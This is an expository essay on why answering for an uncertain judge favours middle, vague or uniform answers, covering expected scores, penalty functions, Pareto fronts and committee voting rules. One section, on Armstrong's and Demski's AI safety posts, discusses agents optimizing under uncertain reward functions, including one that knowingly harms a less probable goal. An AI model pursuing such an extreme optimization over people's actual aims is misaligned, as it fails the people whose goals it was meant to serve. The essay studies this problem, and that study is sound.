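# Why optimizing for an uncertain judge produces bland answers

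## What an uncertain judge is and what counts as a bland answer

People often have to give an answer without knowing how someone else will score it. A student writes for an examiner she has never met, an applicant for a hiring panel, a columnist for a whole readership. Answers written under these conditions have a reputation for blandness, and some of that blandness comes from calculation rather than timidity. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, shows how a sensible person can prefer an answer that nobody much likes.

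Suppose a student has one essay to hand in, and it will be marked out of 10 by one of two examiners, each equally likely. The bold examiner wants a daring thesis and dislikes anything else. The careful examiner wants a survey of the arguments and thinks a daring thesis is showing off. The student can write essay A, which is all thesis, essay B, which is all survey, or essay C, which combines a moderate thesis with a decent survey.

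| Essay | Bold examiner | Careful examiner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: thesis | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B: survey | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C: some of each | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Essay C has the highest average score by two points, although neither examiner would rank it first. The student knows this before she starts writing. Whichever examiner marks her work, a different essay would score higher, but she can't tell which one because she doesn't know who the examiner will be.

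Now suppose both examiners find the mixture, C, muddled and give it a 4. The averages for A, B and C are then 5, 5 and 4, so the student should write A or B. Her uncertainty about the examiner hasn't changed, so uncertainty alone does not make the compromise best. The compromise also has to score well enough with both examiners (here, above 5), which depends on how quickly each examiner's score drops as an answer moves away from their ideal. The odds also matter. If the student hears that the bold examiner has an 80% chance of marking, A averages 8 and beats even the good version of C.

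A few terms make the example general. The *judge* is whoever or whatever scores the answer: a person, a panel, an audience or a computer program. A *judge type* is one of the possible sets of tastes or standards that the judge may have, unknown to the person answering. Types are not the same as people. Two examiners with identical tastes make one type, and an examiner who is generous before lunch and savage after it makes two. The *score function* is the rule giving the score that a judge of each type awards to each possible answer; in the example it is the two middle columns of the table. The *expected score* of an answer is its average score over the judge types, where each type counts in proportion to its probability:

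$$E(a) = \sum_t p(t)\, s(a,t)$$

Here $a$ is the answer, $t$ runs over the judge types, $p(t)$ is the probability of type $t$, and $s(a,t)$ is the score type $t$ gives the answer. For the good version of C, the sum is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 7 = 7.

### One unknown judge and an averaged panel

Suppose instead that both examiners mark the essay and the student receives the mean of their marks. Essay A gets (10 + 0)/2 = 5, B gets the same, and C gets 7. The calculation is the same as before, except that $p(t)$ is now a type's share of the panel instead of the chance of meeting that type. So anything that makes a compromise attractive with one unknown judge makes it equally attractive with a divided panel whose marks are averaged.

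The economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi built an argument in ethics on this equivalence, and Mongin (2001) analyzes that argument step by step in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*. Imagine an observer who compares societies without knowing whose place in them he will occupy. If he gives every place an equal chance and follows the standard theory of rational choice under risk, he ranks societies by the mean of their members' utilities, where a person's utility is a number for how good an outcome is for that person. In Harsanyi's version, the observer also takes on the tastes of whoever he becomes. The student is in a similar position, since somebody else's taste will determine how well she has done. Mongin objects that impartiality alone doesn't imply the conclusion. The argument also assumes, among other things, that ignorance means equal chances and that all observers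 would compare people's situations in the same way. The student doesn't need equal chances, because her sum works with any probabilities, but the problem of comparing one person's scale with another's is harder to avoid.

The two settings still differ in risk. With a single unknown examiner, essay A scores either 10 or 0, while the panel gives it a certain 5. This doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the average, but it matters a great deal to a student who needs a 6 to pass. Essay A gives her an even chance with one examiner and no chance with the panel, whereas essay C passes either way. The equivalence also holds only for panels that average their scores, not for those that vote or let any member veto.

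### When scores can be averaged

Computer scientists call this formula expected expected utility. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, considers software that makes decisions for users whose preferences are only roughly known, and represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over possible utility functions. "Expected" appears twice because the formula averages over both the possible outcomes of a decision and the user's possible utility functions. The student's case needs only the second average, because a finished essay doesn't change.

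Boutilier also warns that such decisions are sensitive to how one writes the utility functions down. Suppose the careful examiner in the essay example holds the same opinions but marks out of 100 instead of 10. That examiner's marks for A, B and C become 0, 100 and 70, and the averages become 5, 50 and 38.5. B now wins because the careful examiner's bigger numbers count for more in the average.

Shifting a scale up or down does less harm than stretching it. If the careful examiner goes back to a ten-point spread but starts from 90, the marks for A, B and C are 90, 100 and 97. The averages are then 50, 50 and 52, and C wins by two points, as it did at the start. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the general rule that adding up different people's utilities requires common units but not a common zero.

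That rule helps in assessing a well-known criticism of the usual way researchers evaluate machine-written text, which is to average several people's ratings. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) point out in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that giving everyone the same scale from 0 to 100 is not enough, since one rater may only use 0 to 10 and another 90 to 100. The criticism is sound, but the example is not ideal. Both raters spread their scores over ten points, so if both rate every text, the difference in ranges doesn't change the ranking. The ranking becomes unreliable when the spreads differ, or when the harsh rater scores one system's texts and the generous rater scores another's.

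Ethayarajh and Jurafsky take from Boutilier a condition under which averaging is safe: all judges agree on which possible outcomes are best and worst, and on the score for each. They think translation can come close to meeting this condition, because you can show every rater a correct and an incorrect reference version. This doesn't work for story-writing, because good stories vary too much. The two examiners also fail the condition if A, B and C are the only possible essays, since the bold examiner's best essay is the careful examiner's worst. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that one may not average ratings where the condition fails, but the result they report from Boutilier shows only that the condition is sufficient.

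The student can avoid this problem more easily because she wants the marks themselves. A 7 counts the same on her transcript whoever awarded it, so she can average marks as she would average money. Comparing scores from different judges becomes a serious difficulty when the expected score is supposed to measure how well an answer serves or pleases the judges themselves. A company faces this difficulty when it averages customers' ratings to find out which reply people like best, though an employee whose bonus depends on that average does not.

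Another approach is to drop scales and ask each judge only which of two answers is better. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had fifteen experts assess 150 Chinese paintings both ways, with five experts for each category of painting. On a measure where 1 means that the experts rank the paintings identically, agreement was 0.795 with paired comparisons and 0.697 with ratings from 1 to 5. However, comparisons don't record how much better one answer is than another. In the essay example, the bold examiner prefers A to C and C to B, and the careful examiner prefers B to C and C to A, whether C scores 7 or 4. That score decided what the student should write, and a record of comparisons leaves it out. For a related reason, Zhao and colleagues keep the ratings on which the experts closely agree and use them to tie the order produced by the comparisons to a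 scale.

### Doubt about taste, strictness and facts

The student is unsure about taste because the examiners want different things. People who answer to a judge are often also unsure how strict the judge is and what the facts are.

Doubt about the facts can produce a table of the same shape, even when nobody disagrees about what a good outcome is. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) describe a doctor, Susan, whose patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. Each condition has a drug that cures it completely but kills a patient who has the other one. A third drug almost cures both. Susan should clearly give the third drug, although she knows that one of the others would work better.

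The same paper's next case involves doubt about morality rather than facts. Susan has one vial of medicine and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee, and she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts fully and that it counts for nothing. The whole vial would bring the human to a welfare level of 50 or the chimpanzee to 100, while splitting it would bring both to 49. If the chimpanzee's welfare doesn't count, treating the human has a value of 50, splitting 49, and treating the chimpanzee 0. If it counts fully, the values are 50, 98 and 100. Splitting has an expected value of 73.5, compared with 50 for each of the other options, so she should split the vial even though she is certain that splitting is only second best. MacAskill and Ord argue that one should handle doubt about moral standards just as one handles doubt about facts, so long as the values that the competing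 standards assign can be compared.

That seems right as a rule for choosing, but the two doubts still differ for anyone who has to read the answer. A blood test could settle which condition the patient has, and a colleague with the same evidence would hedge in the same way, so the doctor's choice of drug reflects the evidence about the illness. The student may know exactly what the evidence on her topic supports and still write the moderate essay. Her reader would learn something about the examiners but could easily mistake it for information about the topic.

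Strictness is different again. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a standard statistical model of rating in which strictness has a term to itself. For a given summary, rater and aspect of quality, the logarithm of the odds of a rating of $c+1$ rather than $c$ is

$$\theta - \rho - \delta - \tau_c$$

where $\theta$ is the quality of the summary, $\rho$ the strictness of the rater, $\delta$ the difficulty of scoring well on that aspect, and $\tau_c$ the height of the step from $c$ to $c+1$. A stricter rater lowers the odds for every summary alike. It follows that the best summary under a lenient rater is also the best under a harsh one, and doubt about strictness in this sense gives a writer no reason to compromise.

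Language models can differ greatly in strictness even when they track human marks about equally well. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most generous models differed by 219 points on the same essays, yet the correlations with human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlations that low leave plenty of room for the models to disagree about which essay is better, and they did. Correcting each model against a sample of human marks removed the constant gap, which reflects strictness, but not the disagreements over particular essays, which reflect taste and probably some noise.

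Strictness does affect what one should say when judges reject whatever falls past a threshold. Human raters often disagree about where that threshold lies. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled for hate speech, and finds that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. On 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they split only between "offensive" and "hate speech". The paper interprets this as disagreement about the threshold, which is plausible, though more than half of the disputed test posts involved some other label.

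A wedding speaker is deciding whether to tell a risqué joke. An easygoing host would give the speech 10 with the joke, a strict host would give it 0, and both would give it 7 without. If the two hosts are equally likely, the speech averages 5 with the joke, so the speaker should leave it out. The numbers come from the essay example, but here the speaker is unsure where a single line falls, so the safe choice is to stop well short of it rather than to find a halfway position between rival ideals.

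### Three meanings of "bland"

The speech without the joke and the moderate essay are bland in different ways. In ordinary use, the word "bland" covers at least three things.

A *middle answer* lies between the ideals of the different judge types. If half a board wants to raise prices by 2% and the other half by 6%, a manager who proposes 4% is giving a middle answer. Such an answer can be exact, and the manager may even believe it is right.

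A *vague answer* conveys less than the speaker knows. For example, a critic who thinks a film is dreadful, and could say why, gives a vague answer if she writes only that fans of the genre will know what to expect.

*Sameness* is a lack of variety across repeated answers or across speakers, whatever position the answers take. A program shows sameness if someone asks it for ten story ideas and all ten are about lighthouse keepers. Ten columnists who all call for the abolition of income tax also show sameness, even though their position is not moderate.

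The causes also differ, as we can see by telling the speaker exactly who the judge is. A student who learns that the careful examiner will mark her essay switches from C to B, because C was the better choice only while she was unsure of the examiner's taste. The critic may stay vague even when she knows her editor's taste, if her worry was that the film might win prizes and make her look foolish. That is a doubt about facts, not taste. Sameness can also persist without any uncertainty. If the careful examiner marks every year, a student who wants the best mark writes a survey every year, because picking the highest expected score means picking the same answer each time the question comes up, apart from ties.

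People who publish complaints about blandness do not always specify which of these they mean. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports a classic criticism of the kind of aggregation that occurs when developers train language models on many people's choices between pairs of answers: it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. "Bland" there means a middle answer. A middle answer could still be precise, and avoiding middle answers would not necessarily stop a model from producing ten lighthouse keepers.

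## When the middle answer has the highest expected score

The student's mixed essay is her best choice if each examiner would give it a 7 and her worst if each would give it a 4. We can explain scores like these by placing all her possible essays on a line, with the pure survey at −1, the pure thesis at +1, and the mixtures in between. The careful examiner's ideal is the pure survey, the bold examiner's is the pure thesis, and each takes off marks according to how far the essay is from that ideal. Suppose the student has heard that the bold examiner has a 90% chance of marking her essay.

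### The mean, the median and the most common ideal

If the penalty is the square of the distance, an essay twice as far from the ideal loses four times as many marks. The expected penalty for an essay at position $a$ is

$$0.9(a-1)^2 + 0.1(a+1)^2$$

The slope of this expression is $2a - 1.6$, which is zero at $a = 0.8$, the mean of the two ideals weighted by their probabilities. With any number of judge types, the slope is twice the difference between $a$ and the mean ideal, so it is also zero at that mean.

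If the penalty is the plain distance, each step changes it by the same amount however far away the essay already is. A small step to the right pleases the bold examiner exactly as much as it displeases the careful one. Since the bold examiner is nine times as likely, the student should move all the way to +1. In general, the best answer is the median ideal, the point with at most half of the probability on either side.

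The third penalty is hit-or-miss, so the essay loses one mark unless it matches the ideal exactly. The student should then aim for the most common ideal (the mode), which here is also +1.

| Expected penalty | Essay at +1 | Essay at 0.8 | Essay at 0 | Essay at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.40 | **0.36** | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| Plain distance | **0.20** | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Hit-or-miss | **0.10** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

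So a 10% chance of meeting the careful examiner changes the essay under the squared penalty and makes no difference under the other two.

With only two types of judge, the median and the mode are always the same, but with three they can differ. Say a consultant has to recommend a ticket price to a museum's new director, who wants free entry (probability 40%), £5 (35%) or £20 (25%). Under the squared penalty, the best recommendation is the mean, £6.75, which is not one of the prices the director might want. Under plain distance it is the median, £5, and under hit-or-miss scoring it is the mode, free entry.

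Penalties can also be lopsided. If the director minds each pound above the ideal price three times as much as each pound below it, the best recommendation is the 25th percentile of the probability distribution for the ideal price, rather than the median. That price is again free entry, so caution leads the consultant to recommend the most radical price on the list.

These are standard results in forecasting, where the unknown is an outcome instead of a judge's ideal. Gneiting (2009) sets them out in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, with a simulation in which a forecaster, Mr. Bayes, predicts a volatile asset price and knows its true probabilities. His beliefs stay the same, but his best forecast changes with the penalty. He forecasts the mean under squared error and 0.455 times the mean under absolute error. He forecasts 2.366 times the mean if the penalty is the error as a share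 of his forecast, and a number as close to zero as possible if it is the error as a share of the actual price. Gneiting concludes that anyone requesting a single-number forecast should either announce the score function in advance or say which feature of the forecaster's beliefs to report.

Many score functions make the mean the best answer, and many others make the median best. But for quantities that come in separate values, such as whole-number grades, hit-or-miss scoring is essentially the only one that always makes the mode best, according to *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021).

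### Concave scores and Jensen's inequality

The squared penalty leads to compromise because the score curve is *concave*, like an upside-down bowl. A straight line between any two points on a concave curve never rises above it, so each further step away from the judge's ideal lowers the score by at least as much as the step before.

By Jensen's inequality, the value of a concave function at the average of several points is at least as high as the average of its values at those points. Suppose the student tosses a coin to choose between the pure thesis and the pure survey. Under the squared penalty, the bold examiner would take nothing off the thesis and 4 off the survey, an average of 2, but only 1 off the even mixture. The careful examiner would take 4 off the thesis and nothing off the survey, which gives the same average, and would also take 1 off the mixture. The mixture therefore scores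 higher on average than the coin toss, whatever the odds of meeting each examiner.

At even odds, the thesis and the survey also have an expected penalty of 2 each, so the even mixture beats them too. With a 90% chance of the bold examiner, the thesis does better than the even mixture, with an expected penalty of 0.4 rather than 1. Jensen's inequality guarantees only that a compromise does at least as well as picking one of the extremes at random, not that it beats the better extreme.

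Plain distance is a borderline case because its score curve is two straight lines. The coin toss and the mixture therefore have the same expected score, and at even odds every essay from −1 to +1 has that score too. Hit-or-miss scores aren't concave.

Most real marking scales aren't concave over the whole range of possible answers. A concave curve on an endless line is either flat or eventually falls below any floor, but an examiner who marks out of 10 can't go below 0. An essay that has already missed the point loses little by missing it further. A realistic score curve is therefore concave near the ideal and flattens out far from it, so whether the middle answer is any good depends on which part of the curve it falls on.

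### How far apart the ideals can be

In the simplest case, an answer counts as right if it is close enough to the ideal and wrong otherwise. For example, Gneiting cites a proposal for judging forecasts of how long patients will live, which counts a forecast of two months as right if the patient dies after one to four months. When a judge accepts any answer within a distance $c$ of the ideal, the best answer is the midpoint of whichever interval of length $2c$ contains the most probability. If the student's examiners accept anything within 0.5, she should write for the bold one. If they accept anything within 1, the even mixture satisfies both, so it no longer matters which examiner is more likely.

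Real judges seldom have such a sharp cut-off, so let the score fall smoothly along a bell-shaped curve:

$$s(a,\theta) = \exp\left(-\frac{(a-\theta)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the judge's ideal and $\tau$ is the judge's *tolerance*, which sets how far an answer can be from the ideal before its score falls sharply. The score is 1 at the ideal, 0.61 at a distance of one tolerance, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three.

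Suppose two equally likely judge types have ideals at $+d$ and $-d$. The middle answer, at 0, has the highest expected score exactly when $d$ is at most the tolerance $\tau$.

| Distance $d$ from the middle to each ideal, with $\tau = 1$ | Expected score of the middle | Expected score of either ideal | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.49 | 0.53 | about +1.0 or −1.0 |
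| 2 | 0.14 | 0.50 | almost +2 or −2 |

If the two judges' ideal answers are at ±2, an answer in the middle scores 0.14 with either judge, while an answer close to one ideal gets almost full marks half the time.

To derive the condition, write out the expected score:

$$E(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\left(-\frac{(a-d)^2}{2\tau^2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\left(-\frac{(a+d)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

The two halves mirror each other, so the slope at 0 is zero, and 0 is either the top of a hill or the bottom of a dip. The second derivative, which measures how the curve bends, tells us which:

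$$E''(0) = \frac{d^2-\tau^2}{\tau^4}\,\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

The exponential is always positive, so the second derivative has the same sign as $d^2 - \tau^2$. If $d$ is smaller than $\tau$, the second derivative is negative and the middle answer is a local maximum of the expected score. If $d$ is larger, the middle answer is a local minimum, and a small move towards either judge raises the expected score.

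A hilltop might still not be the highest one. Setting the slope to zero everywhere, and not just at the middle, gives

$$a = d\,\tanh\left(\frac{a d}{\tau^2}\right)$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that is steepest at zero, with a slope of 1 there. The right-hand side therefore starts with a slope of $d^2/\tau^2$ and then flattens. If that slope is 1 or less, the right-hand side never catches up with $a$ again, and 0 is the only solution. So the middle is the best answer on the whole line whenever $d \le \tau$, including when they are equal.

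The second solution, when there is one, explains the third row of the table. At $d = 1.2$ the best answer is about 1.0, which scores 0.535, while the ideal itself scores 0.528. Someone who should pick a side may therefore still do better by softening the answer slightly. When $d$ is between 1 and about 1.1 tolerances, the middle beats both ideals but loses to an answer a little off-centre.

The bell curve has the shape of the normal distribution, so this result is also known in statistics. Améndola, Engström and Haase (2017) report in *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* that an equal mixture of two normal curves of the same width $\sigma$ has a single peak, at the midpoint, if and only if their centres are at most $2\sigma$ apart. Here the centres are the judges' ideals, which are $2d$ apart, and $\sigma = \tau$, so the condition becomes $d \le \tau$.

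Uneven odds shift the peak towards the more likely judge. For the student with a 90% chance of getting the bold examiner, the best essay is at 0.83 when the tolerance is 3 and at 0.97 when it is 1. The best answer approaches the mean as the tolerance grows, because the top of a bell curve looks like an upside-down parabola, so a very tolerant judge scores nearly the same way as one who uses squared distance. As the tolerance shrinks, scoring becomes hit-or-miss and the best answer approaches the mode.

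Judges usually disagree about several things at once, and the disagreements add up. Ray and Lindsay extend the result to any number of dimensions in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* (2005). In the simplest case, the total distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, each measured in tolerances. Suppose each examiner's ideal lies 0.8 tolerances from the middle in both boldness and formality. If the examiners disagreed on only one of these, the middle answer would have the highest expected score. Because they disagree on both, the distance is $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.64}$, or about 1.13, which is more than one tolerance, so the middle answer no longer scores highest.

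With three types of judge, the middle answer can be a peak in the expected score without being the highest one. Améndola and colleagues describe an example, due to J.J. Duistermaat, with three equally likely ideals at the corners of an equilateral triangle. When the tolerance is about 0.73 of the distance from the centre to a corner, the expected score has four peaks, one at the centre and one towards each corner. The centre scores 0.389 and the other three peaks each score 0.392. A writer who started at the centre and tried only small revisions would find that each one lowered the score, and might wrongly conclude that no answer could do better.

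### Armstrong's robot

When no compromise scores well, a very small difference in probability can determine the best choice. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave an example in 2019. A robot can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. One possible reward function gives 1 point for every turn in the left square, and the other does the same for the right square. The centre square earns nothing. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the first reward function and 49.9% to the second, and it can't find out more. Each turn on the left is worth 0.501 expected points and each turn on the right 0.499, so the robot should go left and stay there forever.

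Armstrong defends the extreme policy, although most people feel that the robot should spend some of its time on the right square. He argues that even a person who wants the robot on the right should accept the policy *ex ante*, meaning before anyone knows which goal will turn out to be more probable. If her goal has an even chance of being the more probable one, serving the likelier goal gives her an average of half a point per turn. A robot that shuttled back and forth to be fair would spend half its turns crossing the centre, so she would average a quarter of a point. She will regret the policy only *ex post*, once she learns that her goal had a probability of 49.9%.

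The argument works only if her goal has a fair chance of coming first. Armstrong thinks this condition often fails in the cases that worry people, because a method for learning goals may favour simple ones while what people really want is complicated. The right goal would then usually come second, so nobody who held it would agree to the policy in advance.

Extremes are also attractive in the example because the rewards are linear and exclusive. The thousandth turn on the left is worth as much as the first, and no square earns points under both functions.

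Armstrong first replaces the linear reward with a diminishing one. After $n$ turns in a square, the next turn there earns $1/(\log n + 1)$ points instead of 1. He also has the robot discount later rewards slightly, so it can't put off changing squares forever. The best policy then returns to both squares infinitely often, whatever the odds. But the returns diminish so slowly that the robot balances its time only when the odds are fairly close. At 50.1%, it has good reason to cross over within a few turns. At 99%, by a rough calculation with natural logarithms, it would stay on the left for about $10^{42}$ turns before a first turn on the right was worth more.

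The effect is larger when returns diminish more steeply. In an earlier post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), Armstrong imagines an agent with 1,000 units to spend on features of the world that people might care about. Five features certainly matter. Exactly 100 of another 1,000 features also matter, but the agent doesn't know which. Each feature rises to the square root of the amount spent on it, so 200 units raise it to about 14. An agent that considers only the five known features spends 200 units on each. An agent that averages over the possibilities spreads its budget much more widely.

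If all features are equally hard to raise, the best amount to spend on each is proportional to the square of the probability that it matters. A feature with a one-in-ten chance of mattering therefore gets a hundredth of what a certain one gets, yet the thousand uncertain features together take two-thirds of the budget. A guidebook writer who doesn't know her readers' interests faces much the same problem in allocating words. She will write a few pages on the cathedral and a line each on dozens of other places, a combination no single reader would have asked for.

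Armstrong also changes the robot example by adding squares that earn points under both reward functions. One new square earns 0.7 under the "left" function and 0.5 under the "right" one, and a second does the reverse. The first is worth 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5, or about 0.60 points a turn, which beats 0.501, so the robot should go there and stay. As with the student's essay C, the middle option has the highest expected score, and this result doesn't depend on diminishing returns. If the new squares instead earn 1.5 under one function and −0.1 under the other, the best square is worth about 0.70 points a turn, and the robot actively harms the less probable goal by staying there.

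Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, is less confident that averaging produces balance. The title of Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. Demski calls the incentive to hedge "fairly weak", because an optimizer will still do something terrible by one standard if that brings moderate gains by many others. Without further assumptions, only a standard with a probability above one half is guaranteed to be considered at all.

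In the comments on the post, Demski describes a machine that thinks its goal is equally likely to be paperclips or staples. It could make "stapleclips" that count as both, but these might take more material. If a stapleclip needs more than twice as much wire as a paperclip or a staple, the machine does better to gamble on one product. Armstrong replied that the one-half rule holds only if value is roughly linear in resources. If the true standard involves steep losses whenever some key ingredient disappears, averaging will protect that ingredient. Demski agreed that some further assumption was necessary, but preferred to look for it in how the candidate standards were learned, since standards that all fit the same evidence should overlap a good deal.

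I think the two positions are compatible, and the bell curve shows why.

Averaging protects a standard only while failing it further would sharply lower its score, as with Armstrong's missing ingredient. Once the optimizer has failed a standard badly, that standard's score levels off, and failing it further does not lower the score any more.

Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI alignment, had a different objection to the robot example. The robot can't learn anything more about its true reward function, whereas real agents usually can. An agent that can gather information nearly always does worse if it just optimizes the most likely goal or the average of the possible goals. Armstrong agreed that agents get bad results when they treat a learning problem as if there were nothing left to learn. So the arithmetic applies to whatever uncertainty remains when the answer is due, and it makes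 sense to check first whether asking a question would reduce it.

### The frontier of achievable scores

We can show all these cases on one graph by plotting each possible answer as a point, with its score from one type of judge on the horizontal axis and its score from the other on the vertical axis. We then discard any answer if another scores at least as high with both judges and higher with at least one. The remaining points form the *Pareto front*, which Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* as the outcomes where no score can improve without another getting worse.

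Answers with the same expected score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the odds. The best answer is the last point on the front that this line touches as it moves outwards. If the front bulges outwards, the best answer at even odds is somewhere in the middle, and a small change in the odds moves it only a little. If the front is flat, a 50.1% belief is enough to move the best answer to one end. If the front curves inwards, the best answer is always at an end.

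The bell-curve judges produce both kinds of curve. With ideals at ±0.5 and a tolerance of 1, the two ends of the front are at (1, 0.61) and (0.61, 1). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.80, 0.80), and the middle answer lies outside the line at (0.88, 0.88). With ideals at ±2, the midpoint is (0.50, 0.50), and the middle answer lies far inside the line at (0.14, 0.14).

Developers of language models run into the same geometry when they combine several scores, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, into one weighted sum. The weights play the part of the probabilities. Lu and colleagues point out that no fixed set of weights can reach the stretches of a front that curve inwards. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *ParetoHqD* that if the whole front curves inwards, only its endpoints ever maximize the sum. (Both papers call such a front "concave", although concave score functions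 are what make a front bulge outwards.)

Neither paper shows how common such fronts are in practice. Gu and colleagues say only that they may arise. Lu and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly, and adjusted the training signal during training. In one comparison, this method had an average accuracy of 85.0%, against 83.2% with fixed weights, and its average answer was 619 tokens long rather than 701 (a token is a word or part of a word). But they also found that the model learned some objectives faster than others, which would be a reason to adjust the weights on a front of any shape.

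Both papers treat the unreachable compromises as a defect of weighted sums. Missing them is a real loss for a developer who wants to offer users every possible balance between two goals, but the student loses nothing, because those compromises have lower expected scores than the extremes. Fairness is no reason to choose them here either. With ideals at ±2, tossing a coin between the two extremes gives each judge type 0.50 on average, while the middle answer gives each 0.14. Both types would prefer the coin toss in advance, for the same reason that Armstrong's imagined person accepts the extreme policy.

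Someone who cared only about the worst possible score would still choose the middle answer, however far apart the ideals were. But Armstrong argues in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) that any good reason for such caution should be included when calculating the expected score.

### Conditions that favour the middle

A middle answer is most likely to have the highest expected score when the judges' ideals are close together relative to their tolerance, counting everything they disagree about. The judges should also be about equally likely, since otherwise the best compromise will be close to the likelier judge's ideal. A workable compromise also has to exist. A restaurant can serve a medium-spicy curry to a table that disagrees about chilli, but a couple who disagree about whether to have a child have no middle option.

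Tolerance is often the hardest of these to judge, partly because it depends on how the judge will use the score. An examiner who only has to decide whether an essay passes will accept a wide range of essays, so the student can safely mix thesis and survey. If the same examiner is choosing one essay out of two hundred for a prize, an acceptable essay gets nothing. A student competing for the prize should decide which kind of examiner she is more likely to have and write the essay that examiner would love.

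## How committees come to choose the broadly acceptable option

A panel that averages its members' marks works like one unknown judge, but many committees vote instead. A show of hands doesn't record how strongly each member feels, and the winning option depends on the voting rule as well as the members' tastes.

### Majority voting and the median member

The best-known result about committees is the median voter theorem, which the Scottish economist Duncan Black published in 1948. Suppose the options lie along a line, like possible prices, and each member has one ideal and likes an option less the further it lies from that ideal on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If the committee has an odd number of members and they vote honestly on two options at a time, the median member's ideal beats every other option by majority vote.

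Suppose the museum leaves its ticket price to five trustees, whose ideal prices are £0, £4, £5, £12 and £20. If someone proposes £8 instead of £5, the trustees at £0, £4 and £5 vote against it, and if someone proposes £3, the trustees at £5, £12 and £20 vote against it. Whatever the rival price, £5 gets a majority, because the median trustee prefers it and so do the two whose ideal prices are on the other side of £5 from the rival.

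The theorem holds however fast a member's satisfaction falls with distance from their ideal. For a single judge of unknown taste, the median was the best answer only under particular penalties, such as plain distance. Under majority voting, the median wins even if the trustees at £12 and £20 would be furious about £5 and the others would barely mind £8. If the last trustee's ideal rises from £20 to £200, the mean rises from £8.20 to £44.20, but the committee still chooses £5.

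However, majority voting produces a compromise only when the median voter wants one. If three trustees want free entry and two want £20, free entry wins and the minority's preference doesn't affect the result. Under the squared penalty, the answer with the best average score would be £8.

The theorem can also fail when preferences aren't single-peaked. A trustee might want either free entry, to bring in crowds, or £20, to pay for the roof, and consider £5 worse than either. With enough members like that, majority preferences can form a cycle. The voting theorists Balinski and Laraki give a real example in *Judge*, from the men's short program at a 2001 figure skating championship. Of the nine judges, five placed Honda above Weiss, six placed Weiss above Tamura, and five placed Tamura above Honda. Whichever of the three is ranked first, a majority prefers another. Committees that disagree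 about several things at once, such as price and opening hours, also usually have no option that beats all the others, and the order of the votes may then decide the outcome.

### The Borda rule and the dispute about it

The *Borda rule* uses each voter's whole ranking. Each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, so an option's total is the number of times voters prefer it to another option.

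Suppose a hundred residents have to decide whether to turn an empty lot into a skate park (A), a car park (B) or a lawn (C).

| Option | Rank among 55 residents | Rank among 45 residents | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: skate park | 1st (2 points each) | 3rd (0 points) | 110 |
| C: lawn | 2nd (1 point each) | 1st (2 points each) | **145** |
| B: car park | 3rd (0 points) | 2nd (1 point each) | 45 |

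The lawn wins, although a majority of residents put the skate park first. If the council drops the car park, which nobody put first, from the list, the skate park beats the lawn by 55 to 45.

Halpern and colleagues credit the complaint that this rule favours bland options to a 2010 book by Balinski and Laraki. The complaint looks a little unfair in the residents' vote, since the lawn is the favourite of 45 people. The student's essays are a better example of the problem. The bold examiner ranks them A, C, B and the careful examiner B, C, A, so each essay gets 2 Borda points. Suppose essay D, a poorer version of the mixed essay C, is added, and the rankings become A, C, D, B and B, C, D, A. Essay C now gets 4 points, two more than before, because both examiners rank it above D. A and B get 3 each, and D gets 2. C wins even if both examiners would give it only 4 out of 10, in which case A and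 B would have higher average marks.

Balinski and Laraki object to rankings in general on these grounds, since one voter may think highly of her second choice while another can hardly stand his. They want voters to grade each option in words everyone understands, and they rank the options by median grade. If 55 residents call the skate park excellent and 45 would reject it, while everyone calls the lawn good, the skate park wins with a median of "excellent". If six of its supporters reject it instead, its median drops to "reject" and the lawn wins. A divisive option can do very well under this method, but only while a majority supports it.

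The economist Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, defends the Borda rule by arguing that the car park is relevant after all. All 45 residents who prefer the lawn to the skate park rank the car park between the two, while the 55 who prefer the skate park rank the lawn right behind it. Maskin takes this as a sign that the 45 care more than the 55 about the choice between the lawn and the skate park.

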